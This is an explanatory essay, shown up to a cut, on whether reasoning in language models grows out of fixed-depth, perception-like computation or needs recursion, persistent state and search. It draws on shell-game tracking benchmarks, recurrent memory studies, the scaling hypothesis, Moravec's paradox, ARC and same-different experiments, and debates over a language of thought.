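# Does reasoning scale from perception-like computation, or does it need recursion, persistent state and search?

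## What perception-like computation, recursion, persistent state and search are

An artificial neural network is a computing system whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such networks had their first broad success in perceptual tasks such as recognising faces, speech and handwriting. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, now also work through problems in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this second ability comes from more of the same kind of computation or depends on machinery that recognition doesn't need. They disagree partly about facts and partly because linguists, programmers and network designers use words such as "recursion" and "state" in different ways.

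Two small tasks help define these terms. In one, a system gets a photograph and has to name the object in it. In the other, it watches someone put a ball under one of several identical cups and repeatedly swap pairs of cups, then has to say which cup hides the ball.

Perception-like computation is a learned mapping from input to output that takes the same number of steps for every input, easy or hard. Everything the photograph task requires is in the picture at once, so a network can pass the pixels through a fixed series of stages and stop.

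In the cup game, no single frame of the video is enough to tell where the ball ends up. The effect of the tenth swap on the ball depends on where the ninth left it, so a longer game means a longer chain of dependent steps. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) uses a version with five cups and up to sixteen swaps in training. The ball is visible only at the start, so a system can find it reliably only by composing the swaps.

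Small changes to the cups can turn the game back into the photograph task. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) audited the cup videos in an existing benchmark and found that many had transparent cups or cups that looked different from each other, so a model could match appearances instead of tracking. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set but 31% on the 65 clips with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, where guessing gives 33%. The best models have since improved. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 score far above chance on shuffled cup games, while open video models from eight families are still close to chance.

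"Perception-like" here describes the fixed-step design of most image-recognition networks, not how eyes and brains work. People follow the cups with little conscious effort, and it feels like seeing. Animal vision also has many feedback connections, which are the starting point of *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020).

### How a transformer computes

Current language models use a network design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position in the text a long list of numbers. A layer then updates every list in two steps. First, attention lets each position draw on earlier positions, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Then a second calculation updates each list separately. The next layer does the same with its own parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A network's size is usually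 measured by how many parameters it has. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to predict the next token. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another in a forward pass, and the number of layers sets it. Width is the amount of computation the network does in parallel within one step. A longer text has more positions and so takes more total computation, which engineers count in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), but the depth stays the same. A description of a hundred swaps goes through exactly as many layers as a description of two. Complexity theory shows that a fixed stack of layers can still do more than one might guess.

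Writing text adds a loop. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) expresses it as $x_{t+1} = x_t \| f(x_t)$, where the network's output $f(x_t)$ is appended to the text so far, $x_t$, to form the next input. A model that has written "after swap 3 the ball is on the left" reads that sentence on the next pass, so all its layers can work from that intermediate result. Such written steps are called a chain of thought (CoT), and reasoning without written steps is called no-CoT reasoning.

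### Recursion and its near relatives

Recursion is applying an operation to its own result, as many times as the problem needs. In the cup game, the operation is to take the ball's position and change it if the swap involves that position. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left and middle puts it in the middle, swapping middle and right puts it on the right, and swapping left and middle again leaves it on the right. The operation is applied once per swap, so a game of three hundred swaps would take three hundred applications.

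Recurrence alone is less than this, because a recurrent network carries the result of one step into the next but may do too little with it. *The Role of Recurrent Memory in Event-Based Vision* (Xiang, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared several recurrent memories on a shell game for cameras that register only changes in brightness. Three discs became indistinguishable, two of them repeatedly swapped places, and the models had to identify where the target ended up. Every model was right when there were no swaps. With swaps, the simpler memories kept giving the target's starting position, which is correct only when the number of swaps is even. These memories either keep old content or let it fade, and they add new content that depends only on the layer's current input. The two designs that did follow the target use the delta rule, which erases what the memory holds under a given key before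 writing there. Their accuracy also fell as the number of swaps grew.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) prove a similar result in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. Two well-known recurrent designs, S4 and Mamba, are limited in much the same way as transformers, despite their recurrence.

A loop can also run a fixed number of times. Any recurrent network that runs for a finite time unrolls into an equivalent network without loops, with one copy of the loop for each iteration. So a network that always runs its loop eight times still does perception-like computation, but reuses its layers. Looped models are transformers that run some of their layers several times in one forward pass. Their computation is perception-like only if the number of iterations doesn't vary with the problem. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) distinguishes this repetition in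 depth from recurrence over time, in which each new video frame updates the state left by earlier frames.

In linguistics, the word "recursion" brings to mind sentences inside sentences, such as "Clara said that Anna thought that Ben left." *Recursion beyond language* (Martins, Cook and Villringer, 2026) distinguishes recursion from this kind of nesting. For example, applying the rule $N_i = N_{i-1} + 1$ repeatedly generates every natural number without any nesting. *On recursion* (Watumull, Hauser and colleagues, 2014) calls it a fallacy to equate recursion with embedded phrases, because recursion is a property of the procedure, while embedding is a property its output may have.

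Programmers use "recursive" in a third sense, for a function whose definition refers to itself. The Source Academy edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* notes that this describes only how the code is written. One of its examples computes factorials (such as 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) with a function that calls itself but keeps only a running product, a counter and a limit. The textbook calls that process iterative. It reserves "recursive process" for one that builds up pending operations, all of which must be stored. Both processes are recursive in the broader sense given above, since both feed results back into the same operation.

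The loose use of "recursion" has carried over to AI. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes code that hands pieces of a long prompt to further copies of a model. By default those copies make no calls of their own, so the process is closer to delegation. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), each copy can call another, to any depth, and returns only its answer to the copy that called it.

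### Persistent state

Persistent state is an internal record of a changing situation that a system updates with each new input and carries forward. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) write it as $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, meaning that the new state depends on the old state and the latest input. In the cup game, $s$ is the ball's place and $x$ is a swap. State tracking means computing the present situation from a starting point and a series of changes. Remembering a fact is the easy part. Most of the models that Liu and Lee tested were almost perfect when nobody moved the cups, but their accuracy dropped steeply after a single swap.

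Unlike persistent state, the knowledge stored in a model's parameters doesn't change during the cup game. It may include that cups are opaque and that conjurors cheat.

A readable record of past inputs is not state either. A full list of swaps determines where the ball is, but a system still has to compute the ball's position from that list. Attention is very good at finding an earlier item in a text, but Mozer and colleagues distinguish that kind of lookup from maintaining a state.

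*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Hangman host who sees only the public conversation cannot both keep the word secret and answer as one fixed word requires. Suppose the board shows "_at", so that "bat" and "cat" both still fit, and the player guesses B. A host with "bat" in mind must say yes and a host with "cat" in mind must say no, but the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so a host that relies on it alone will behave the same way in both. Standard chat interfaces discard a model's private reasoning between turns, including the secret word. In the paper's tests, memory systems that retrieve stored notes also failed, while a private memory that the model updated every turn restored consistency. Hangman therefore requires persistent state unless the host gives the word away, whereas in the cups example state only saves working the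 answer out again from the record.

### Search and general reasoning

Search means generating alternatives, evaluating them and returning to earlier ones when a line fails. Neither of the opening tasks involves search, since a game of cups has only one sequence of events to follow. A version that does would give the solver the cups' present order, a target order and a short list of permitted swaps, and ask for a sequence of swaps that gets from one order to the other. The solver might try a swap, judge whether it helps, and go back if it leads nowhere. Search relies on the other mechanisms, because the solver repeats one kind of step and has to remember where it branched. It is called learned search if the network acquired the procedure in training, rather than running inside a search program that someone wrote around it.

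*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses "search" more broadly. It defines reasoning itself as a search through intermediate states, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what has come up so far. The idea is an old one (the paper quotes Descartes and Locke), but starting from this definition would settle too much in advance, because a forward pass with a fixed number of steps could not count as reasoning, whatever problems it solved.

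General reasoning is defined here by its results, without assuming what kind of computation it requires. It means reaching correct conclusions on unfamiliar problems across many subjects, including problems where the number of dependent steps varies and is not known in advance. Recall and skill at a single game do not count. A model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time, is a rough measure of how far it gets.

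### What "needs" can mean

The claim that reasoning needs one of these mechanisms can mean four things. The strongest is that a task is impossible without the mechanism, as Hangman is for a host that sees only the conversation.

A weaker claim is that a solution exists but training does not find it. With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a network of fixed depth can compute in principle. Yet Liu and Lee cite several studies in which models applied this rule to longer sequences only when they used intermediate steps. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, find the same gap in a large family of recurrent networks. These networks can track a state in principle, but they cannot correct small errors in it. The errors accumulate, so the tracking they learn works only for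 a limited number of steps.

A network may also be able to do without a mechanism if it is made much larger. Unrolling a loop takes a copy of every neuron for each turn, so a network without loops might match a recurrent one but be a thousand times larger. In other cases, a mechanism is useful but not necessary. On recordings from a car, Xiang and colleagues' detector scored 47.9 out of 100 without memory and 55.2 with the best kind of memory. For the objects that produced the least signal, memory raised the score from 21.5 to about 52, so its usefulness depends a good deal on the case.

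These claims are easy to confuse. A proof about arbitrarily long games implies little about a game of five swaps, and the failure of one trained model does not show that a larger one must fail.

### Where a mechanism can sit

Designers can build a mechanism into a network, as they do with a delta-rule memory, but training can also produce one that the design does not contain. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to compute the order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles, then examined the networks' internal activity. The models had learned to combine neighbouring shuffles, then combine the results, and so on. Each layer doubled the number of shuffles covered, so eight shuffles would take about three layers. The researchers found no evidence that the models simulated the shuffles step by step. Some models first used an odd-or-even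 test to rule out some of the possible answers.

The mechanism can also come from outside the network, through text, tools or code. Liu and Lee trained Molmo2, an open video model, to write out the objects' paths before answering, which brought its score above 90% on their own cup test. Outside help can also fail. In *Ask About the Right Moment*, one model's accuracy on synthetic cup games fell from 100% to 38% when it received correct tracking data together with the shuffled video, because it relied on its own reading of the video. The location of the mechanism matters to the argument because a language model that writes out its steps is a fixed-depth network inside a loop of text, and one can credit its successes to either the network or the loop.

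### Two readings of "multiplicative extension"

One way to state the view that reasoning scales from perception-like computation is that reasoning is a multiplicative extension of perception. This could mean that reasoning needs a fixed multiple of the resources perception needs. As an illustration, if a system with ten billion parameters recognises objects as well as a person does, and the multiple is twenty, then two hundred billion parameters are enough for reasoning. It could also mean that reasoning improves steadily as the same network gets larger, with some further gain from each doubling of its size.

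Either claim can be true without the other. Steady gains might reach human-level reasoning only at a size nobody can build, and a fixed multiple might hold for a system that spends all the extra computation on search. The claim of a fixed multiple is also harder to defend if the work grows with the problem, because a game of three hundred swaps would then have a different multiple from a game of three.

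## The case that reasoning is perception-like computation at larger scale

The view that reasoning is perception-like computation at larger scale has no single author. Its supporters assemble it from physiology, neuroscience, robotics and machine learning, roughly as follows:

1. Perception already involves inference, because the senses deliver too little to settle what is out there.
2. The same kind of brain tissue does the perceiving and the reasoning.
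3. Reasoning arrived late in evolution and rests on perceptual skill, so it can't have needed much new machinery.
4. One network design, trained on prediction, gained reasoning ability as engineers made it bigger.

Therefore general reasoning takes more of the computation that perception uses, and no mechanism of a different kind.

Most of the people behind these premises never accepted that conclusion, and several of them proposed something close to its opposite.

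### Seeing as inference

Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, described perception as unconscious inference. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the visual system has to infer which one is there, without the viewer noticing. If recognising a face already means drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence, then reasoning about a contract or a theorem might be the same activity with more evidence to weigh.

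Visual neuroscientists often divide recognition into two phases. Only the first is perception-like in the sense used here. It is a feedforward sweep of about 150 milliseconds, in which signals travel once up the chain of visual areas. The second phase is slower and recurrent, with signals going round in loops. *Hybrid predictive coding* combines both phases in a single model. The sweep produces a best guess, using the same mapping for all inputs and ignoring the current context, and the recurrent phase refines that guess for the scene at hand.

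*The power of the feed-forward sweep* gathers evidence that a feedforward sweep is enough for at least a crude form of object recognition. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* found that very deep artificial feedforward networks can go further and separate an object from its background, which the brain probably uses feedback to do.

But very deep networks may owe some of their success to repetition. *Going in circles is the way forward* describes an experiment by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, a very deep design for image recognition. They forced groups of layers to share parameters, which makes the network formally equivalent to a recurrent one, and it scored about as well as the unconstrained version. The same review describes a recurrent network that stops once its confidence is high enough, so it spends longer on hard images. It was about as accurate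 as each of three feedforward networks of different sizes when it used the same amount of computation on average. On this task, recurrence added flexibility and saved hardware but did not improve accuracy for the same amount of computation.

Helmholtz's premise that perception involves inference still holds, but it is too weak to support the argument. "Inference" here means reaching a conclusion that the evidence does not guarantee. Perception requires this because retinal images are ambiguous, but that ambiguity does not imply that one fixed pass can handle both a proof with ten dependent steps and one with ten thousand.

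### One kind of cortex

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and its different regions deal with vision, movement, language and planning. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of them process their inputs in basically the same way. He held that neither the motor cortex nor the sensory cortex is specially built for its role. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) recounts that the anatomical support came from counts of nerve cells in narrow samples through the depth of the cortex, which gave about 110 cells nearly everywhere. Mountcastle's repeating unit was the column, a vertical group of cells that takes an input and computes an output. On this view, the cortex used to plan a route differs from the cortex used to see the road mainly in where its inputs come from.

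According to Haueis, most neuroscientists today would dispute that the cortex consists of uniform columns. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) lists problems that remain after seven decades of better methods. Nobody can find the columns' boundaries, and 90% of the synapses in question connect to cells more than 100 micrometres outside the smallest proposed column. Many areas do not respond in columns. Columns also vary between species and individuals. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lack the columns that sort visual signals by eye.

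The regional differences matter more for reasoning. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that in macaques and marmosets, one common type of nerve cell branches in more complex ways in higher visual areas than in the primary visual cortex. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* defends a repeated circuit but confines the theory to sensory cortex, citing evidence that frontal cortex performs different computations. Neuroscientists associate planning and reasoning most with frontal cortex, so the premise of a repeated circuit is weakest in the region where the scaling view most needs it.

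Defenders of uniformity can respond by dropping the claim about columns and keeping the claim about wiring. A "canonical microcircuit" is a standard pattern of connections between cell types, with no fixed boundaries. In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning*, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) hold that one canonical circuit "underlies everything the neocortex does", though they also keep the columns. Whether all mammals share one wiring pattern is still an open question.

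Even if reasoning needs recursion, that may not set it apart from perception, because the cortex has loops too. In the standard wiring diagram, cells in the upper layers exchange signals with cells in layer 5, forming a loop. *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* notes that feedback connections between areas may even outnumber the forward ones. *Going in circles is the way forward* rejects the view, which it calls convenient, that feedback does auxiliary work, such as directing attention, while the forward sweep does the real computing. It cites, among other evidence, experiments that disturb perception by intervening when returning signals reach a visual area.

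In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) accept that the cortex is largely uniform, and conclude that general intelligence requires a rich internal model of the world that a system can query in many ways. Their own vision model uses feedback for "explaining away", in which one hypothesis accounts for the evidence and its rivals lose support. The model uses the same machinery to answer several kinds of question, such as what an object is and which parts of it are hidden. A uniform cortex would therefore be a good reason to think that perception and reasoning share their machinery, but that machinery has feedback loops. A supporter of the scaling view can still unroll the loops into a larger feedforward network, but that network needs more neurons.

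### Reasoning as a thin layer

The evolutionary premise came from disappointing results in robotics. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. But when researchers attached cameras and mechanical arms to computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec concluded that reasoning is, in an absolute sense, much easier than perceiving and acting. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas rational thought may be less than a hundred thousand years old. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because of the older sensorimotor knowledge beneath it. The contrast between what is hard for people and what is hard for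 machines became known as Moravec's paradox.

The late arrival of reasoning is compatible with both the scaling view and its alternative. A hundred thousand years seems too short for evolution to invent a new kind of computer and long enough to add more of an existing tissue, which would favor scaling. But a small change can also alter what a circuit does, and closing a loop between two existing areas may be a small change.

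Moravec told neither. The robots in *The Universal Robot* acquire reasoning in their fourth decade, when engineers join a robot's simulator of its surroundings to a conventional reasoning program. The simulator would supply neat facts, such as that a knife is on the countertop, and the program would reason from them. A perceiving machine with a separate symbolic reasoner on top is nearly the reverse of the strong view. (Moravec also extrapolated from the retina to the computing power of a whole brain, and that calculation has had a longer life in arguments about size.)

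In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the paradox and points out that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. AI researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to look paradoxical. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012, a change the paradox did not predict.

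Narayanan also thinks the early programs misled Moravec, because they reasoned only in closed worlds with complete rules, like stacking blocks. Reasoning in open-ended settings requires common sense, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system can learn without it. That would weaken the paradox and lend some support to the scaling view, because it would make reasoning inseparable from perceptual knowledge. But reasoning could depend on perceptual knowledge and still use a different kind of computation.

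### One design, made bigger

The remaining premise comes from machine learning and has the most direct evidence. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but then general methods that could use far more computing power overtook those programs.

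In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Sutton names learning and search as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search and used little learning. Sutton objects to building in what people know about space, objects or other minds. He would instead build in general procedures for finding such things out. People often cite the essay as an argument for making networks larger, but it also supports scaling search, which is one of the disputed mechanisms.

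The essayist Gwern comes closest to the strong view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3. This language model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once engineers have a design they can apply fairly uniformly, as the brain applies its own, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern adds that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains. He attributes to the laboratory DeepMind a "weak" version, in which researchers still have to invent each module of a mind but can then scale it up.

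Gwern argues that prediction leads to reasoning because of the errors that remain once a model has learned the easy patterns. One measure of a model is the average number of bits it needs to specify each next character, given the text so far. Random guessing needs 8. Learning how often letters occur lowers that to about 5, learning words to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to just under 3. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the output sounds human for a few sentences. People manage about 0.7. The remaining gap consists of errors such as ice cream melting in a freezer, or a character who died ten sentences ago being alive again. Fixing one kind of error lowers the average very little, and even perfect use of "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. But after learning the easy patterns, a model can improve only by fixing such errors, and many of them require logic or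 a grasp of causes. Similarly, a network can memorise sums for a while, but an internet's worth of text contains so many that a procedure for adding eventually takes less room than the list.

Gwern argued that a model with low enough error would have to be intelligent, but acknowledged that training might not produce one. There might be too little text in the world, the model might have to be absurdly large, or abstraction might need an entirely different architecture. Gwern took GPT-3 as evidence that these fears were mostly unfounded, and two years later judged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the hypothesis had held up.

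This argument is about what a good predictor must get right, and it leaves open how. A network that correctly predicts the end of a story about cups has to determine where the ball is, by whatever means its design allows. Gwern doesn't seem to think the means matter much. Gwern supposes that recurrent networks would probably have worked as well as transformers, only less efficiently, and counts among the benefits of scale that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned tree search implicitly, although MuZero also runs a search procedure that its designers wrote. The hypothesis is therefore a strong claim about size that leaves largely open whether fixed-step computation is enough for reasoning.

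Engineers who enlarge a transformer usually add layers as well as width, and Gwern suspected that GPT-2 had been too "small or shallow" for what GPT-3 could do. Both models also use their earlier output as input when generating text. A larger model's better reasoning could therefore come from its width, its depth or its use of its own output, so the growth of reasoning without chain of thought is the fairer measure for this view.

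### Learning symbols instead of building them in

People have long doubted that neural networks can handle symbols. Algebra requires applying exact rules in an exact order, since (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. A network that learns to recognise chairs works less exactly, by placing new images near the chairs it has already seen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommends a hybrid, with a hand-written module for symbols on top of a network for patterns.

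The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defend neural networks in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agree with Marcus that human-like AI must manipulate symbols, but deny that the ability has to be built in. Marcus's position fits the nativist tradition in psychology, which treats symbol manipulation as an inborn capacity from which language and mathematics derive. Browning and LeCun offer an empiricist account instead, in which people invented symbols to coordinate with one another and each child learns to use them with general learning abilities. On this account, when we calculate silently, we are copying what people do aloud and on paper. If brains can acquire the skill this way, a network might too, from enough examples of symbols in use.

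They also have practical objections to the hybrid. Training improves a network through many tiny adjustments, which requires its calculations to vary smoothly, but the output of a module of discrete rules changes in jumps. Such a module would also force all reasoning through a bottleneck that its programmers designed.

When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Marcus takes these failures as proof that the system never understood the structure of the sentence. Browning and LeCun see an ability that comes in degrees and is improving, and they note that critics in every generation have announced the limits of neural networks and been wrong. But this record supports pure scaling less than it seems to, because by their own account new training methods, such as backpropagation in the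 1980s and self-supervised learning more recently, and not size alone, overcame some of the earlier obstacles.

They also write that nobody can build human-like intelligence just by scaling up. The progress they hope for includes "an expansion of working memory for simulating and evaluating outcomes", which sounds a lot like persistent state and search. If their argument succeeds, a network doesn't need a *built-in* symbolic module, but it might still have to learn something that works like one.

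### Puzzles that models fail to see

Some apparent failures of reasoning are failures of perception. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy, but AI models long did poorly on them, which many researchers took as evidence of a gap in reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models were instead failing to perceive the grids correctly. They observe that people also struggle when the same puzzle is printed as rows of numbers.

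They tested this by splitting the task in two. In the first stage a model described each image in words, one image at a time, so that no description could give away a pattern running across several images. In the second stage a model received the descriptions along with the puzzle and had to solve it. With the same model in both stages, success rose on all three sets of ARC-style puzzles:

| Puzzles | Model | Images only | With descriptions |
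|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

Swapping models had a much larger effect. When the stronger GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and the weaker LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, success on ACRE reached 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o scored alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 puzzles per set and attributed about 80% of the failures to perception.

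That figure needs some care, because Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. If a model misread the grid, any later reasoning error went uncounted. When the descriptions reduced perception errors, more reasoning errors appeared. On the Mini-ARC sample, perception errors fell from 39 to 24 while reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. On Bongard-LOGO, perception errors fell from 32 to 13 while reasoning errors rose from 6 to 14 and became the majority.

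Wang and colleagues credit the whole improvement to perception, but writing a description also gives a model extra passes and text it can use afterwards, which are among the mechanisms in dispute. Both models are also several generations old.

The study weakens one popular argument against the scaling view, since a low ARC score may have little to do with reasoning. It gives the view less direct support, because its design depends on treating perception and reasoning as separate steps. Solvers built for ARC don't settle the question either, because two different kinds do well. Wang and colleagues mention one that treats the puzzles as image-to-image translation, using a standard vision design with extra training on each puzzle, and others that are small recurrent networks.

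### What would count against the view

A better test would use problems that stay easy to see while the number of dependent steps grows, such as cup games with more and more swaps, so that failures could not be attributed to perception. It would count against the view if models that write out no intermediate steps stopped improving on such problems as they got larger, while looped models of the same size kept improving.

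Supporters of this view also have to say how much larger than a perception network a reasoning network may be. A large enough network can reproduce any finite loop, so a view that allows unlimited size is compatible with almost any result. If a network had to grow substantially for every few extra reasoning steps, that would count against the claim that a fixed multiple of the perception network's size is enough, even if some enormous version eventually passed the test.

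Researchers could also find evidence against this view inside a model that reasons well, if it had learned to keep a running record of the situation or to try out alternatives and discard them. Supporters would then have been wrong to call the computation perception-like, because recognising a face in a photograph requires neither. They could still fairly say that training at scale had been enough to produce those mechanisms, without anyone building them in.

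## The case that reasoning needs mechanisms of its own

People who think reasoning needs its own mechanisms disagree about which ones. Philosophers of mind have mostly argued for structured symbols, and vision scientists for feedback and attention. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a slow, deliberate mode of processing, and François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wants systems that build a new program for each new problem. Mozer and colleagues argue for persistent state. A network could have one of these and lack the others, so each argument needs its own evidence.

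### Thoughts with parts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, an attack on the neural networks of the day. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, because a person who has the parts and a rule for combining them can form both thoughts. But a neural network might have a unit that stands for the first thought and nothing that stands for the second. It could be systematic, but only if someone happened to train it that way.

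Fodor and Pylyshyn added a direct argument for recursion. They argued that people can understand any number of new sentences, which suggests that people apply a few rules over and over.

They also anticipated the reply that a network could be systematic by combining symbols according to rules. Such a network, they said, would only be a way of running a symbol system on neuron-like hardware, and the theory of thought would still be a theory of symbols. By that standard, a language model that learned to handle symbols from text would support their view, even though nobody built the symbols in.

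Marcus made the complaint more concrete in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would see that the output is the same as the input and copy odd numbers correctly too. Marcus concluded that the network had no variables, which are placeholders that let one rule apply to any content. Each output unit had learned its own digit separately, and the unit for the last digit had been trained only to produce 0.

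Connectionists, as defenders of neural networks were then called, looked for ways to represent structure in lists of numbers. Paul Smolensky's tensor products (1990) multiply a list that stands for a role, such as the one who loves, by a list that stands for whoever fills it. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum object in *The Best Game in Town* that the original parts lose their identity in this operation, so the network only simulates combination.

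Other researchers changed the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained an ordinary transformer on a long series of small invented languages, making it work out from a few examples how new words combine. It became about as systematic as people on such tasks. But it still failed when the answers had to be longer than those in its training, as one would expect of a system without recursion.

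Quilty-Dunn and colleagues have restated the older position for the 2020s. They describe a "language of thought" as a format with six properties:

- separate parts
- roles that stay the same whoever fills them
- predicates that apply to arguments, as in "Mary is tall"
- logical operators such as NOT and OR
- availability for automatic inference
- abstract content

They don't require all six properties but predict that these will tend to occur together. Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which people learned invented concepts, such as "wudsy" for the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models that stored only features, or similarity to remembered examples, matched people's answers poorly. Models with one logical connective did better, models with the full set of connectives did better still, and models that also had quantifiers (words like "all" and "some") did best.

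Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that neural networks, perhaps transformers, may one day match such data, and that some languages of thought are not recursive. Their argument is about the format of the representations a system computes with, and a network could hold structured representations and still pass them through a fixed number of layers. The data are therefore good evidence against a mind that works only by resemblance, but fairly weak evidence for loops or search.

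One of their best examples comes from perception. The visual system keeps a temporary record, called an object file, for each object it tracks. People can keep tracking an object while its colour and shape change, or after they have forgotten both. They also sometimes attribute one object's colour to another. So the record seems to have one part that picks out the object and other parts for its properties. An object file is also a small piece of persistent state, so if this account is right, human perception already uses one of the mechanisms in dispute.

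### Same or different

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, asked why networks that can tell dog breeds apart have trouble detecting whether two simple shapes are the same. They trained nine feedforward networks on 23 visual puzzles, using a million images per puzzle. The networks learned many of the puzzles about position, such as whether one shape lies between two others, but did uniformly worse on puzzles about sameness. In the hardest, one shape is a mirror image of the other. People had learned it from about six examples, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

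Those puzzles used different pictures, which might have caused the difference. Kim and colleagues therefore made images that worked for both kinds of question. Each basic image showed two small square patterns on a blank background. In one task, the network had to classify the patterns as side by side or one above the other. In the second, it had to classify them as identical or different. It learned the position task almost at once. On the sameness task it did worse as the image got larger, and when the image was more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs never got above chance. A network with twice as many layers and another with more than twice as many parameters both reached higher accuracy when they learned the task, but they more often failed to learn it.

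Larger patterns did not hurt the network's performance, although there are vastly more possible large patterns than small ones. The researchers inferred from this that the network was not memorising patterns. It was probably learning templates that subtract one region of the image from another. Each relative placement of the two patterns needs its own template, and a larger image has room for more placements.

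They then put each pattern in its own image and passed the two images through two copies of the same network, with a final stage to compare the results. This system learned the sameness task within five million images at every image size.

Kim and colleagues take this as support for feedback, because they think brains pick out objects through attention and grouping, which probably depend on it. But the system that solved the task was feedforward. The experimenters had done the grouping for it, and it could then compare the two objects without feedback. Separating the objects, which most people would call seeing, was the hard part, and comparing them, which looks more like reasoning, was easy.

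Newer networks can do the task without such help. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini and colleagues (2023) found that certain transformers pretrained on other images could learn sameness and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of picture. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori and colleagues (2024) looked inside vision transformers and often found two stages, one that extracted the features of each object and a later one that compared the objects. Without being designed to, a fixed stack of layers had learned something like the grouping that Kim and colleagues supplied, so their phrase "fundamental inability" was too strong.

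### Early and late vision

Kreiman and Serre make a broader case for feedback in *Beyond the feedforward sweep*. They accept that the first sweep through the visual areas is enough for rapid categorisation. Experimenters can isolate this sweep by showing an image and replacing it with visual noise 50 to 100 milliseconds later. The noise seems to disrupt the later feedback but not the first sweep. People can still categorise the image, but they do worse on tasks that take more processing, such as completing a pattern from its visible parts.

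Kreiman and Serre think that the image networks of the time were limited to this early phase. To work out which of two keys fits a lock, a person has to do more than label each one. Kreiman and Serre follow the vision scientist Shimon Ullman, who proposed that the brain performs such tasks by combining simpler operations, like searching a scene or tracing a contour.

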